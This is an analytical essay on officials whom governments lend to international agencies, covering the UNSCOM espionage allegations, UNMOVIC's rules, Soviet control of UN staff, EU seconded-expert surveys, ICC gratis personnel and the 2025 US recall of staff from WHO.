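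After the March report on the camera relays, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat earlier denials. Ekeus doubted the report because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything strange. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Some circumstantial evidence supports Gellman's account. UNSCOM technicians had detected unexplained bursts of radio signals when American U-2 spy planes flew overhead, and British intelligence had intercepted a message from an Iranian agent who suspected an American listening post in the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Neither shows that the signals came from the camera relays.

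Ritter made the broadest allegations. He resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of cutting off intelligence that UNSCOM needed. US officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. In a book due out in 1999, Ritter claimed that he had planned some of the most complicated inspections with a senior CIA official, and that CIA paramilitary officers had served on the teams. He also wrote that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it.

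CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that Ritter did not offer proof for all of these claims. The coup allegation remains the least well supported, and a White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to bring down the Iraqi government. Ritter's inside knowledge of the scanner operation makes him a valuable witness, but he had proposed the operation himself and later lost access to its results.

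### How much of the damage came from loans?

The newspaper reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, though the inspections had ended before they appeared. Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and stopped the routine monitoring on 31 October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged that the reports might have destroyed the commission's credibility. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, Crossette (1999) cited officials and diplomats who said the inspection system was now less likely to survive. On 4 February 1999 Butler, who already had critics on the Security Council, announced that he would not seek another term.

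Reliance on national equipment explains most of the scanner controversy. Even if every inspector carrying a scanner had been a UN employee, UNSCOM would still have needed a foreign intelligence service to decode the recordings. After March 1998 nobody had to carry a scanner, and the United States controlled the devices, the decoding and the distribution, which putting staff on UN contracts would not have changed.

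If Gellman's account of the camera relays is right, loans played a larger part, because the US government chose the technicians and UNSCOM had no engineers of its own who understood the system well enough to check their work. Lending the installation crew was much easier than the alternatives, though a government could also hide an antenna in donated equipment or get an agent hired on a UN contract without lending anyone.

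Gellman's sources also said that the CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere with it. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. If the sources were right, a deputy on loan knew something about his own organisation that the lender had hidden from both chairmen he served. This would be the most direct evidence of divided loyalty in the affair, but the sources were anonymous.

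The General Assembly's 1997 limits on loaned staff did not apply to UNSCOM, which reported directly to the Security Council and had its own staffing rules (United Nations, 1997). In March 1997, Cuba alleged that states were using staff loans to the Secretariat to obtain sensitive information. UNSCOM inspectors were already carrying scanners in Iraq by then, but Cuba showed no sign of knowing about the scanners.

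### A successor with its own staff

The Amorim panel drew the first lessons in March 1999. It recommended limiting the use of cost-free personnel, employing more inspectors directly and holding all of them to enforceable contracts. It also said the inspectors should buy monitoring technology independently, do more scientific analysis themselves and have a long-term, independent source of funds. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* connected the advice on staff to the spying reports.

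In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under resolution 1284, its staff would be international civil servants subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, recruited from as many countries as possible and trained in both weapons technology and Iraqi culture. Hans Blix, a former Director General of the IAEA, became executive chairman. Blix thought that governments had controlled the people they lent to UNSCOM, or that those people had at least felt loyal to their employers (RFE/RL, *Hans Blix Discusses UNMOVIC Organization*, 2000).

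His organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) issued in April, changed four things:

- **Contracts.** The UN would employ and pay the staff. Specialists for particular inspections would come from a roster of people UNMOVIC had already trained, and would receive UN contracts when called up. Blix could still accept a cost-free expert, but only in special circumstances and with his express approval.
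- **Equipment.** A technical division would install and maintain everything UNMOVIC used, including equipment that governments supplied. Under this rule a government could no longer send its own crew to build a camera network and tell the commission almost nothing about it.
- **Incoming intelligence.** Governments could give secrets only to Blix or to one small office, whose head would assess them critically and share them only with people Blix named.
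- **Outgoing information.** Intelligence would flow one way, from governments to UNMOVIC, and concern only its mandate.

The Amorim panel had proposed the one-way rule, in almost the same words, before it became closely associated with Blix. In an interview republished by the Global Policy Forum, Blix later explained that he refused to reward intelligence services with inspection data, and that he thought their best reward would be for the inspectors to find the weapons.

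The rule had an unavoidable gap, because UNMOVIC could not get useful intelligence without asking questions. The plan allowed it to ask providers for clarification and tell them what would be of particular interest. An intelligence service could guess from these requests what the inspectors already knew and where they might go next. UNMOVIC could limit this by routing the requests through one office.

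UNMOVIC's budget came from a share of the money Iraq earned by exporting oil under UN supervision, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. The agency could therefore pay its own inspectors without asking the General Assembly for dues or governments for donations. Few agencies have such a source of money, and without it the Council's staffing rules might have gone unfunded.

### What the new rules cost

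By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Those who remained on government contracts had to compete with outside candidates for the new jobs. Blix expected to hire some of them for their knowledge of Iraq, according to Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that he planned to start with about 40 people in New York and a six-week training course that summer, and recruit the rest later.

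Recruiting this slowly did little harm, but only because Iraq did not agree to let inspectors back until September 2002. Inspections resumed that November, so UNMOVIC had two and a half years to hire and train people. If Iraq had accepted resolution 1284 in the spring of 2000, Blix would have had to send a partly staffed team, postpone inspections or borrow experts again. UNSCOM had no such waiting period in 1991.

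The loss of expertise drew more criticism. By late 2002 UNMOVIC had assembled 220 experts from 45 countries, of whom 80 at a time would work from Baghdad, according to TIME's *The Task of the Inspectors*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* described their lack of experience but suggested that better equipment might compensate. Jon Wolfsthal, a non-proliferation specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the paper that an inspector did not have to be an expert in biological weapons to be useful. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new rules on recruitment and intelligence sharing might hinder the inspections.

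The inspections went faster than many had expected. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 350 in their first two months, about six a day, with unrestricted access to Iraqi sites, according to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (2003). They had only three and a half months before the United States and its allies invaded. Blix criticised this when he left office in June 2003.

Later evidence supported the inspectors' findings. Linzer (2005), in *Panel*, reported the conclusions of a commission appointed by President George W. Bush. Before the war, US intelligence had made new claims about uranium from Africa, mobile biological laboratories and drones that could spread anthrax or sarin. UN inspectors tested and disproved each claim before the invasion. The IAEA deserves some of the credit because it investigated the uranium claim.

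This is good evidence that inspectors on UN contracts could contradict the most powerful government that gave them intelligence. Loaned inspectors might have reached the same findings, but governments that disliked them could have recalled the inspectors, and sceptics could have blamed the findings on the inspectors' employers. It is weaker evidence about skill, because UNMOVIC was mostly checking claims that turned out to be false, whereas UNSCOM had to uncover a real biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden for four years. Iraq also gave UNMOVIC better access because an army was gathering on its borders, not because of the inspectors' contracts.

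### Monitors from both sides in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) kept its borrowed staff but drew them from rival governments. All 57 of its participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, agreed in March 2014 to send a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. The mission's unarmed civilian monitors recorded shelling, troop movements and the position of heavy weapons. From 2015 the mission could have up to 1,000 monitors.

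Participating states seconded most of the monitors and paid their salaries, while the OSCE chose among the nominees and paid a living allowance. The monitors came from more than 40 countries, and Russia lent several dozen. No single lender dominated the mission as the United States had dominated UNSCOM's technical work. A monitor who wanted to hide a violation would have had to persuade colleagues from other countries to leave it out of a report. The mission also published daily reports, so a government gained less from its own source inside, at least for what the reports covered.

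The mix of lenders did not prevent leaks, and it may even have given both sides access to inside information. In October 2015 the mission removed a Russian monitor who, while drunk, had reportedly said he came from Russian military intelligence. The mission confirmed that he had broken its code of conduct but not that he was a spy. In July 2018 the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russian intelligence had obtained internal documents, including notes on monitors' personal habits and weaknesses. These could have come from a loaned monitor, a local employee or the hackers who, the OSCE confirmed in 2016, had broken into its network. No public finding appears to have settled which.

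Borrowing monitors from many countries did not guarantee the mission's access or survival either. Armed groups regularly stopped patrols regardless of the monitors' nationality, mostly in areas outside the Ukrainian government's control. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, the United States and Britain withdrew their monitors from Ukraine. Russia then blocked an extension of the mission's mandate, which expired on 31 March.

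Russian-backed forces detained several of the mission's Ukrainian employees in the east that April. Most of the remaining international monitors had left by then, but the Ukrainians had no foreign government to bring them home. In September a separatist court in Luhansk sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison for treason. The OSCE said they had only been doing their jobs.

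## Do loaned officials serve the agency or the lender?

Most loaned officials draft rules, check files and prepare meetings, and in that kind of work a favour to the lender is hard to see. Suppose the agriculture ministry of a country that exports a lot of flowers lends a plant-health specialist to an international body that sets import rules for cut flowers. The loan could affect her drafts in several ways.

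The ministry's influence starts when it chooses whom to lend. It can pick a specialist who already thinks border checks are too strict, and then it never has to tell her what to do. It also pays her salary and will decide what job she gets when she returns, so she has a reason to avoid a draft that would annoy her old director. Researchers call this career incentive the revolving door. While she is away, former colleagues ring to ask what the agency is planning, and she learns from their questions what they want. She may also favour her country's approach out of habit. If she has spent 15 years in a system where growers certify their own plants, that system will look normal to her, and she would probably recommend it even without any pressure from the ministry.

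Other pressures encourage her to serve the agency. An agency manager directs her work every day. She wants the respect of other plant-health specialists, who will notice weak science. Colleagues from importing countries also read her drafts. In an interview for Suvarierol and van den Berg's *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels*, a Dutch official on loan to the European Commission said that people who sounded like national representatives lost authority there.

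A loaned official may also hope for a permanent job at the agency, which gives her a reason to please it. The UN's six-month bar on hiring people from type II loans stops them from getting ahead of other candidates, but it also reduces their incentive to please the UN.

### The Soviet Union's hold on its UN staff

Soviet nationals in the UN Secretariat were formally ordinary staff, but they were all on secondment from Moscow, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR*. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) describes in detail how Moscow managed them. It lists 773 Soviet employees across the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself and 69 at the IAEA.

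By this account, Soviet ministries and intelligence services put forward candidates for UN jobs, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved each one. Soviet citizens did not apply to the UN themselves. A new official reported to the Soviet mission before starting work at the UN. The mission gave him instructions, appraised his work and monitored his loyalty.

He also had to report every contact with a foreigner, so Soviet staff avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops. This weakened everyday friendships with colleagues from other countries, one of the things that might have drawn Soviet staff towards the UN.

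The mission also took their pay. Each employee handed his whole UN salary to a finance clerk, who gave him back what a mission employee of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The committee's report estimates the proceeds at about $20 million a year, or roughly $26,000 per employee. It traces the practice to the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates in international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. An official's standard of living therefore depended on his rank in the Soviet system and hardly at all on his UN grade.

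US intelligence agencies prepared the report, according to a footnote in it, and they were hardly neutral about the Soviet Union. The week before publication, Senator William Roth, a member of the committee, publicised its most striking claim, that 200 of the roughly 800 Soviet employees were spies. He had already introduced a bill to restrict their travel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985). Congress later passed restrictions in an amendment named after him, as the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* notes. The committee's report names few sources, and outsiders cannot check the figure of 200 spies.

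The report describes a carefully planned operation, but some of its details do not help that case, which makes them easier to believe. In 1983, three children of senior Foreign Ministry officials had jobs in the Secretariat. Ministries that only occasionally sent people abroad generally kept weak and informal links with them, so control was probably tighter for an intelligence officer than for a doctor the health ministry had sent to the World Health Organization.

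During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, non-Communist delegates saw a Soviet Under-Secretary-General pass five pencilled notes to his country's delegate, and they complained. A case from 1983 is harder to interpret. The United States protested that a UN trade conference paper, which Soviet employees had influenced, distorted the comparison between Soviet and Western aid. The employees may have been following orders from the Soviet mission, or they may have sincerely believed what the paper said.

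### An official who broke with his lender

Vladimir Yakimetz worked at the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977 on a five-year secondment, according to the International Court of Justice's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987). He revised Russian translations and later moved to programme planning. On 8 February 1983 the head of his office told Yakimetz of plans to request another extension of his contract, which was due to end that December. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his posts in the Soviet government.

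The Secretary-General soon barred Yakimetz from UN buildings, although he was still under contract. That October, Yakimetz asked for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. Under a General Assembly resolution, staff with five years of good service were to receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The UN turned him down. The United Nations (1987) summary of the case quotes an aide to the Secretary-General, who told the New York Times that an extension had needed Soviet consent and "the Soviets refused".

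Yakimetz took his case to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff disputes. In 1984 it ruled that he had no right to expect another contract and that the Secretary-General had given him reasonable consideration. The International Court of Justice reviewed this judgment in its advisory opinion of 27 May 1987, *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*. All 14 judges agreed that the Tribunal had addressed whether his secondment legally prevented the UN from employing him further. The Court found by 11 votes to 3 that the Tribunal had made no error of law relating to the UN Charter.

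The vote makes the UN's position look stronger than it was. The Court was checking for errors of Charter law and held that it should not retry the case. It remarked that the Tribunal could instead have read the officials' statements as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than the Secretary-General was ready to admit.

Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, found the evidence much clearer. His *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987) relied on a letter of 21 December 1983, in which the UN told Yakimetz that it could not forward his name to the appointments board because his contract rested on a secondment from his national civil service. Schwebel also doubted that the Secretary-General could have been seriously considering a career for Yakimetz while regarding his eating lunch in the cafeteria as potentially disruptive. In Schwebel's view, the Secretary-General had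 effectively let Moscow decide, contrary to Article 100.

The Yakimetz case is evidence of how much a lender could affect an official's career even after he had left its service. Other Soviet officials had good reason to conclude that the UN would not protect anyone who broke with Moscow. Nothing in the case suggests that Yakimetz had favoured Moscow in his work, and his performance ratings were excellent.

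Few governments that lend staff today have the kind of control over them that the Soviet Union had over its officials. A Dutch civil servant who falls out with her ministry can resign and go on living in The Hague, so the Soviet example is a poor guide to how she will behave.

### The European Commission survey

The European Commission borrows officials on a much larger scale than the UN. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors*, tested how far these officials acted independently of governments. They invited all 1,098 of the Commission's seconded national experts to complete an online survey between January and April 2011, and about 400 replied. The researchers considered this group the least likely of the Commission's personnel to be independent, because its members had two employers and would generally go back to the first.

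The survey measured attachment with two pairs of questions. In one pair, respondents rated how far they felt they represented the Commission in their daily work, and how far they felt they represented their country's government. In the other, they rated how much emphasis they put on the best interests of the Commission, and on those of their home country, when putting forward a proposal. The researchers subtracted the country score from the Commission score, so someone who answered 4 for the Commission and 2 for the country would score +2.

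Trondal, Murdoch and Geys wrote in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that the experts leaned towards the Commission overall. But an official who feels strongly tied to both employers gets the same score, zero, as one who feels tied to neither, although the first is far more likely to face a conflict. So the separate answers can matter as much as the difference between them. Experts from federal states, for instance, reported weaker attachment to both their country and the Commission. The researchers suggested that these experts might feel more loyal to their region, but they had no data to test this.

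The survey only weakly supported the revolving door theory, which holds that people who expect to return home are less independent of their governments. How the Commission treated its experts seemed to matter more. Those who felt it treated them like permanent staff identified more with the Commission's role than those who felt treated differently.

This suggests that an agency could win loyalty fairly cheaply by giving loaned staff the same induction, meetings and appraisals as everyone else. However, the causation could run the other way, since someone who already feels at home in the Commission may be less likely to notice unequal treatment. The finding also suggests a possible drawback of common safeguards. Keeping loaned staff away from confidential work, as the Secretary-General proposed at the UN in 1997, limits what they can leak but may make them feel like outsiders.

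### Loyalty to a profession

An earlier survey suggests that asking people to choose between their country and the Commission misses much of what they care about. In 2004 Jarle Trondal, one of the researchers behind the 2011 survey, wrote to 125 seconded experts and received 72 replies. He also did 22 interviews the following winter. His paper *An Institutional Perspective on Representation. Ambiguous representation in the European Commission* (2006) distinguished four roles an expert might play: government representative, Commission representative, member of a department and independent expert.

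Respondents felt most loyal to their profession and their department, less loyal to the Commission as a whole, and least loyal to their home government. An official drafting a transport rule may therefore think mainly about what her department wants and what other transport specialists will say.

Trondal also asked how seconded experts from other countries behaved, a question that gives respondents less reason to flatter themselves. Respondents saw most of these experts, too, as independent experts or department members, and few as government representatives. Some thought France was an exception, and one said the French government consulted its experts directly.

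Trondal's explanation of these differences is less convincing. Higher-ranking respondents were more likely to see other experts as government representatives. Respondents whose work in Brussels resembled their job at home were also more likely to do so, though the link was weaker. Those who socialised with colleagues of other nationalities were less likely to. Trondal treated these results as evidence of what shapes an expert's own role, but he was comparing respondents' rank and social life with their opinions of other experts. Senior officials may simply see more lobbying by governments. Trondal himself urged caution because the sample was small and heavily Scandinavian.

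### What Dutch experts did for their ministries

Semin Suvarierol and Caspar van den Berg, who worked at Dutch universities, studied one country's experts in more depth. They surveyed 46 of the 62 Dutch experts then at the Commission and 44 former ones, most of whom had served between 2001 and 2005. They also did 28 interviews.

Just over half of the serving experts used their Dutch network every week, and the same share sent written information to their home organisation every month. One interviewee said an expert could warn colleagues at home early enough for them to form alliances, prepare amendments or even plan "sabotage strategies". The Commission also benefits from these contacts, because it needs to know whether governments are likely to accept a proposal.

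The Dutch experts said they received no instructions from their government. One said that the British government, by contrast, sent its experts instructions and position papers. Respondents thought their influence came mainly from what one called "thinking as a Dutchman". One real case resembles the example of the flower specialist. An expert from the agriculture ministry worked on plant and animal health barriers to trade, and said openly that the Netherlands, as an exporting country, had a strategic interest in the subject.

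The 2011 survey may have found so little sign of a revolving door partly because officials have little reason to please a ministry that is unlikely to reward them when they return. Among former Dutch experts, 57 per cent still held the rank they had before they left, and only 27 of 43 still worked for the employer that had lent them. Many described their ministry's attitude as "out of sight, out of mind".

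A lender that takes more interest in its experts could have more influence. The Dutch agriculture ministry managed its experts' careers more consistently than other ministries, and seven of its eight former experts in the study still worked there. Some had been promoted to jobs that suited them.

Even without such a policy, the prospect of going home affected some people. One expert told Suvarierol and van den Berg, "The Commission is my boss, but I will go back," and said they were careful when criticising the Netherlands.

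### Reasons to doubt the reassuring answer

All these studies rely mainly on what officials reported about themselves and their colleagues. Seconded experts are required to serve only the Commission's interests, so few would want to admit to doing anything else, even in a survey. Sincere loyalty also does not determine how someone behaves. The Dutch experts stressed that they remained loyal to the Commission, yet many regularly sent information to their ministries and saw no contradiction.

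Only 400 of the 1,098 experts, about 36 per cent, replied to the 2011 survey. Suppose 300 of those who replied leaned towards the Commission. That would be three quarters of the replies, but the share among all the experts could be anywhere from 27 to 91 per cent, depending on the 698 who did not answer. The extremes are unlikely, but an official secretly working for a ministry would have had a reason to ignore the survey.

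The experts may also have felt attached to the Commission before they joined it. Most of those whom Trondal surveyed in 2004 favoured European integration before they arrived, and 52 per cent said their attitude had not changed since. People who dislike the EU are presumably less likely to seek a posting in Brussels. Officials were also not randomly assigned to loaned or permanent jobs, or to good or bad treatment, so the surveys cannot show how the loan itself affected them.

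Averages can also hide rare cases. If 1 per cent of the Commission's experts had been working for their governments in 2011, that would have been 11 people, too few to change the overall result. The Commission can probably tolerate that, because a loaned expert's draft passes through several layers of management and governments then negotiate over the proposal, all knowing that each has its own interests. An arms inspectorate has less margin for error. At UNSCOM, if the press reports were right, a few technicians were enough to turn the camera system into a listening post.

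Most EU governments also want the Commission to know their views, and a ministry that hears about a draft early gains a modest advantage over its partners. A weapons inspectorate, by contrast, may inspect an enemy of the lender, and a leaked list of that state's facilities could help someone bomb them. Trondal cites research that found similar roles among secretariat staff at the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries. Neither organisation inspects weapons, so this research is weak evidence about how loaned weapons inspectors behave.

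### Is it the lender or the nationality?

If loaned Dutch experts wrote rules that suited the Netherlands, the cause could be the loan or their nationality. Permanent Dutch officials might write similar rules, because they grew up in the same country and trained in the same system. Separating the two explanations requires comparisons in which loyalty to the lender and the influence of nationality would lead to different rules.

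| What to compare | If officials favour their lender | If they share a national outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Loaned and permanent officials of the same nationality | Loaned officials favour their country more | Both groups favour it about equally |
| Officials on loan from two ministries that disagree | Each favours its own ministry's position | Both lean the same way |
| An official's work before and after the home government changes its policy | It soon follows the new policy | It stays much the same |
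| An official's work before and after resigning from the home employer | The bias fades | The bias continues |
| Officials on loan from a country other than their own | They favour the country that pays them | They favour the country they come from |

The Dutch study contains a rough version of the first comparison. The loaned experts said that permanent Dutch officials had far less direct contact with ministries at home, and saw them as more independent of their country. This suggests that being on loan increases contact with home ministries beyond the effect of nationality. But this is the loaned experts' impression, and Suvarierol and van den Berg did not compare what the two groups wrote.

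Comparing the drafts of loaned and permanent officials could mislead, because a ministry may lend people who already agree with it. They would favour its position without any loyalty to it. Following the same person over time deals better with this problem. If an expert's advice changed whenever a new minister took office, her original opinions could hardly explain the change. An agency could also assign similar files at random to loaned and permanent officials and have reviewers judge the work without knowing who wrote it.

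The last comparison in the table may be the most practical, because some lenders, such as Norway at the UN, already pay for staff from other countries. If those staff gave Norway's priorities more weight than colleagues in similar jobs did, their nationality would not explain the difference.

Leaks are easier to interpret than drafts. An official might write a draft that goes easy on her country's exporters because she shares a national outlook with them, but that outlook would not explain how a confidential file reached her ministry.

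The distinction also affects what an agency should do about any bias it finds. Replacing a loaned Dutch official with a permanent one would help if the official had been looking after the ministry's interests. If the bias came from a way of thinking that most Dutch specialists share, the agency would do better to have someone from another country check the draft.

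## How does reliance on lenders change what an agency can do?

Even if the flower specialist on loan from an exporting country's agriculture ministry is completely impartial and does good work, her ministry still affects the agency. The agency now has one more person working on cut flowers and nobody extra working on, say, a wheat disease in countries with no experts to spare. If her manager has no money to replace her, he may hesitate to publish something that would make the ministry recall her. The agency's other members get the flower work free, so they have little reason to pay for a permanent post.

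All of this can happen without anyone breaking an oath, so undertakings cannot prevent it and loyalty surveys cannot detect it. There is good recent evidence from the International Criminal Court (ICC) on how lenders affect which work an agency chooses, and from the World Health Organization (WHO) on what happens when a lender withdraws its staff.

### National experts at the International Criminal Court

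The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, lets it use gratis personnel only "in exceptional circumstances". They may come only from states that have joined the court, international organisations and non-governmental organisations.

The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report on draft guidelines for the selection and engagement of gratis personnel* (2005) sets out detailed rules that the court proposed to its members. Much of the draft resembles the UN's 1999 instruction, including the month's notice and the six-month wait before people on loan could take a job at the organisation. Lenders would pay a charge for office support, as most had at the UN, and people on loan could supervise staff only on technical matters.

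That December, the members adopted guidelines stricter than the UN's in one respect. Amnesty International's *Secondments of investigators to the OTP* points out that the guidelines omit the UN's second ground for accepting a loan, urgent help with a new mandate. The court may borrow an expert whose skills it lacks and does not need continuously, but a sudden increase in ordinary investigative work is not a valid reason to borrow staff.

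Such an increase came in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Karim Khan, then the court's prosecutor, said he would open an investigation and ask members for money and national experts. By May, 21 states had told him they were willing to lend people. That month he sent 42 investigators, forensic experts and support staff to Ukraine, his office's largest single field deployment. In his statement, in Diplomat Magazine's *ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan QC announces deployment*, he thanked the Netherlands for lending "a significant number" of experts for the mission.

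By September governments had committed 74 experts from judicial, legal, military and police services, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2022). An independent review in 2020 had found the investigation division 87 full-time staff short of what it needed for basic work. The 74 experts would have covered 85 per cent of that shortage if all had been investigators. Some were not, but the number is still far larger than the guidelines' wording about rare specialists suggests.

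Few lenders published details of their offers. Canada authorised increasing its police deployment from three officers to ten. Britain offered seven lawyers, two police officers skilled in gathering intelligence from public sources, and a police liaison officer to speed up the exchange of information between Britain and the court. The liaison officer would help the investigation and would also learn early what information the court was seeking.

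### Who decided where they worked?

On paper, the court decided what its loaned experts worked on. Khan asked for experts to work across all the court's investigations, and his office assigned them to teams according to their experience, their skills and its own needs. Each expert reported to a team head, took an oath and signed a confidentiality undertaking. The office also refused to let donors tie money to a particular investigation, though they could choose among three priorities, such as new technology or support for witnesses.

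Some governments described their help as support for a particular investigation. Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, Dominic Raab, said the court had asked for more police and lawyers "to aid their investigation into Russian war crimes in Ukraine", according to Police Professional's *Specialist UK police and legal team to support ICC war crimes investigation*. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that some states had made the court look politicised by publicly linking their contributions to the investigations in Ukraine or Palestine. A lender can also favour one investigation without saying so. If a government offers analysts who speak Russian but none who speak Dari, the court would struggle to use them to interview witnesses from Afghanistan.

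Amnesty International expected governments to lend people mainly where it suited them, and warned of a two-tier system with large, prompt investigations in some places and small, struggling teams in others. It also thought most lenders would be powerful Western states. If investigators from NATO countries dominated the work in Ukraine, critics could more easily dismiss the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the alliance's legal arm. Amnesty International's *The ICC at 20* argued that the response to Ukraine had left the court with no budgetary excuse for inaction on Afghanistan and Nigeria. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the same contrast more hopefully, arguing that governments had set a standard they should now meet everywhere.

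*Beyond rhetoric*, a law article, disputes the simplest version of this criticism, which attributes the different response only to bias towards European victims. It also attributes the response to Russia's attack on another country and to Ukraine's ambiguous place in the world order. This is a fair point about motives, but the effect on staffing is the same even if lenders have good reasons for caring more about one war than another.

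The court's best answer to the criticism is how it assigns people. In September 2022 it had ten seconded investigators in Ukraine and planned to have 16, each for at most 12 months, with regular staff eventually replacing them. Those ten were only 14 per cent of the 74 experts governments had committed, which seems to support the court. But other experts may have worked on Ukraine from The Hague, and some of the 74 may not have arrived yet. A breakdown of all 74 by investigation would be much more convincing.

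Ukraine's government has since approved an agreement to second its own police officers, prosecutors and other officials to the ICC's office in the country, the Odessa Journal reports. These officials know the language, the places and the national case files, and the court would struggle to find such people elsewhere. But the court can investigate crimes by either side in the war. Even if every Ukrainian secondee is scrupulous, a team that relies on them will be better equipped to investigate Russian soldiers than Ukrainian ones, so the court would need other people for cases against Ukrainian troops.

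### When borrowing becomes routine

Four years after Khan's appeal, the prosecutor's office is still asking governments for staff. The International Criminal Court's *Secondment Specialised Profiles Needs Assessment 2026* (2026) lists a need for 42 people across 19 kinds of expert. The office describes the skills it wants before governments respond, which limits lenders' choice, but they still decide which of the 42 to supply.

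Some of the jobs fit the guidelines well. For example, the office may need an expert in flying drones over large crime scenes for only part of the year. Other jobs look like permanent work. The office wants six cyber forensic investigators, and it now collects digital evidence in most kinds of case. It also wants a public information officer with five years' experience in journalism or communications, a role that any large court needs all the time.

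Members might let this continue because neither the lender nor the others have a strong reason to propose a permanent post. Suppose an investigator costs €150,000 a year and one government pays a tenth of the court's budget. A permanent post would cost that government €15,000 a year and the other members €135,000. If the government lends an investigator instead, it pays the full €150,000 but chooses whom to offer and can end the loan at any time. The others save €135,000 a year for as long as the loan lasts. The head of the investigation, however, could plan further ahead with a permanent post.

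The 2022 budget supports this only in part. The prosecutor asked for 26.6 per cent more money for the following year, and the budget committee recommended raising the whole court's budget by 16 per cent, so it still backed more regular spending despite the arrival of free experts. But it recommended only four of the 15 new established posts he had requested, and wanted some of the others to be temporary. Caution about long-term costs, rather than the loaned staff, may explain this.

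Campaigners for the court mostly saw the loans as a result of underfunding. The Coalition for the ICC (2022) blamed the underfunding on some members' insistence on keeping the court's growth to a minimum, and saw the appeal for gratis personnel as confirmation that the court lacked resources. No Peace Without Justice (2022) thanked the lenders but said the prosecutor should not have had to ask. A shortage of money can lead an agency to borrow staff, and the borrowed staff can then make the shortage easier for members to ignore.

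Donor-funded posts can also influence which permanent posts members are asked to create. In 2022, an EU grant was to pay for 20 positions at the ICC for up to 18 months, mostly to build and run a new digital evidence unit. The court expected regular staff to take over from late 2023. The Registrar, who runs the court's administration, saw no financial liability because members would decide later whether to continue the funding. He was right about the law, but by then members would be choosing between paying for a working unit and closing it. This would give the unit an advantage over proposals that had attracted no donor.

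The budget committee also warned that voluntary funds might make some parts of the court grow faster than others. Extra investigators can eventually lead to more trials, which means more work for judges and for the defence lawyers whom the court pays through legal aid. If donors strengthen only the prosecutor's office, delays may grow elsewhere in the court and the defence may fall behind, even if all the loaned staff are fair.

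### A lender calls its people home

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, the UN's health agency. Leaving required a year's notice, but in the same order Trump also told federal agencies to "recall and reassign" government personnel working with WHO, according to CBS News' *CDC staff ordered to cut off communication with WHO*. The recall could therefore begin before the formal exit.

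Six days after the order, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told all staff who worked with WHO to stop doing so immediately, according to *CDC ordered to stop working with WHO immediately, upending expectations* (Stobbe, 2025). Experts predicted in the first few days that this would set back efforts to investigate and stop outbreaks of mpox and the Marburg virus in Africa. The instruction covered CDC staff who worked with WHO from their desks in the United States as well as those on loan.

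| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders the withdrawal and the recall of personnel |
| 23 January 2025 | WHO freezes all but critical recruitment |
| 26 January 2025 | The CDC tells its staff to stop working with WHO |
| January to June 2025 | WHO cuts almost 3,000 positions, 22 per cent of its staff |
| 22 January 2026 | The United States formally leaves WHO |

The US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* says the government recalled personnel and contractors from WHO's Geneva headquarters and its offices worldwide, and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. Neither the US government nor WHO appears to have published how many people went home, which programmes they left or who had taken over their work by late 2026. The damage is therefore hard to judge, and WHO's members can't easily tell which programmes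 would be at risk if another large lender left.

WHO eliminated the 3,000 positions reported in KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* because it had lost US money, so the figure is not a count of recalled Americans. But the loss of money and the loss of American staff made each other worse. An agency that loses a borrowed epidemiologist would normally try to hire another. *WHO Freezes Recruitment and Slashes Travel to Mitigate US Withdrawal* (Cullinan, 2025) reported that WHO had frozen most recruitment within three days of the order. A government that both lends staff and pays a large part of the budget can withdraw the experts and the money to replace them at the same time.

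US officials were also to find partners in the United States and abroad to take over activities that WHO had carried out with US involvement, according to Mexico Business News' *World Health Organization Responds to US Withdrawal Notification*. If they succeeded, the work would continue, but Washington would choose the arrangements and WHO's other members would have no say in them.

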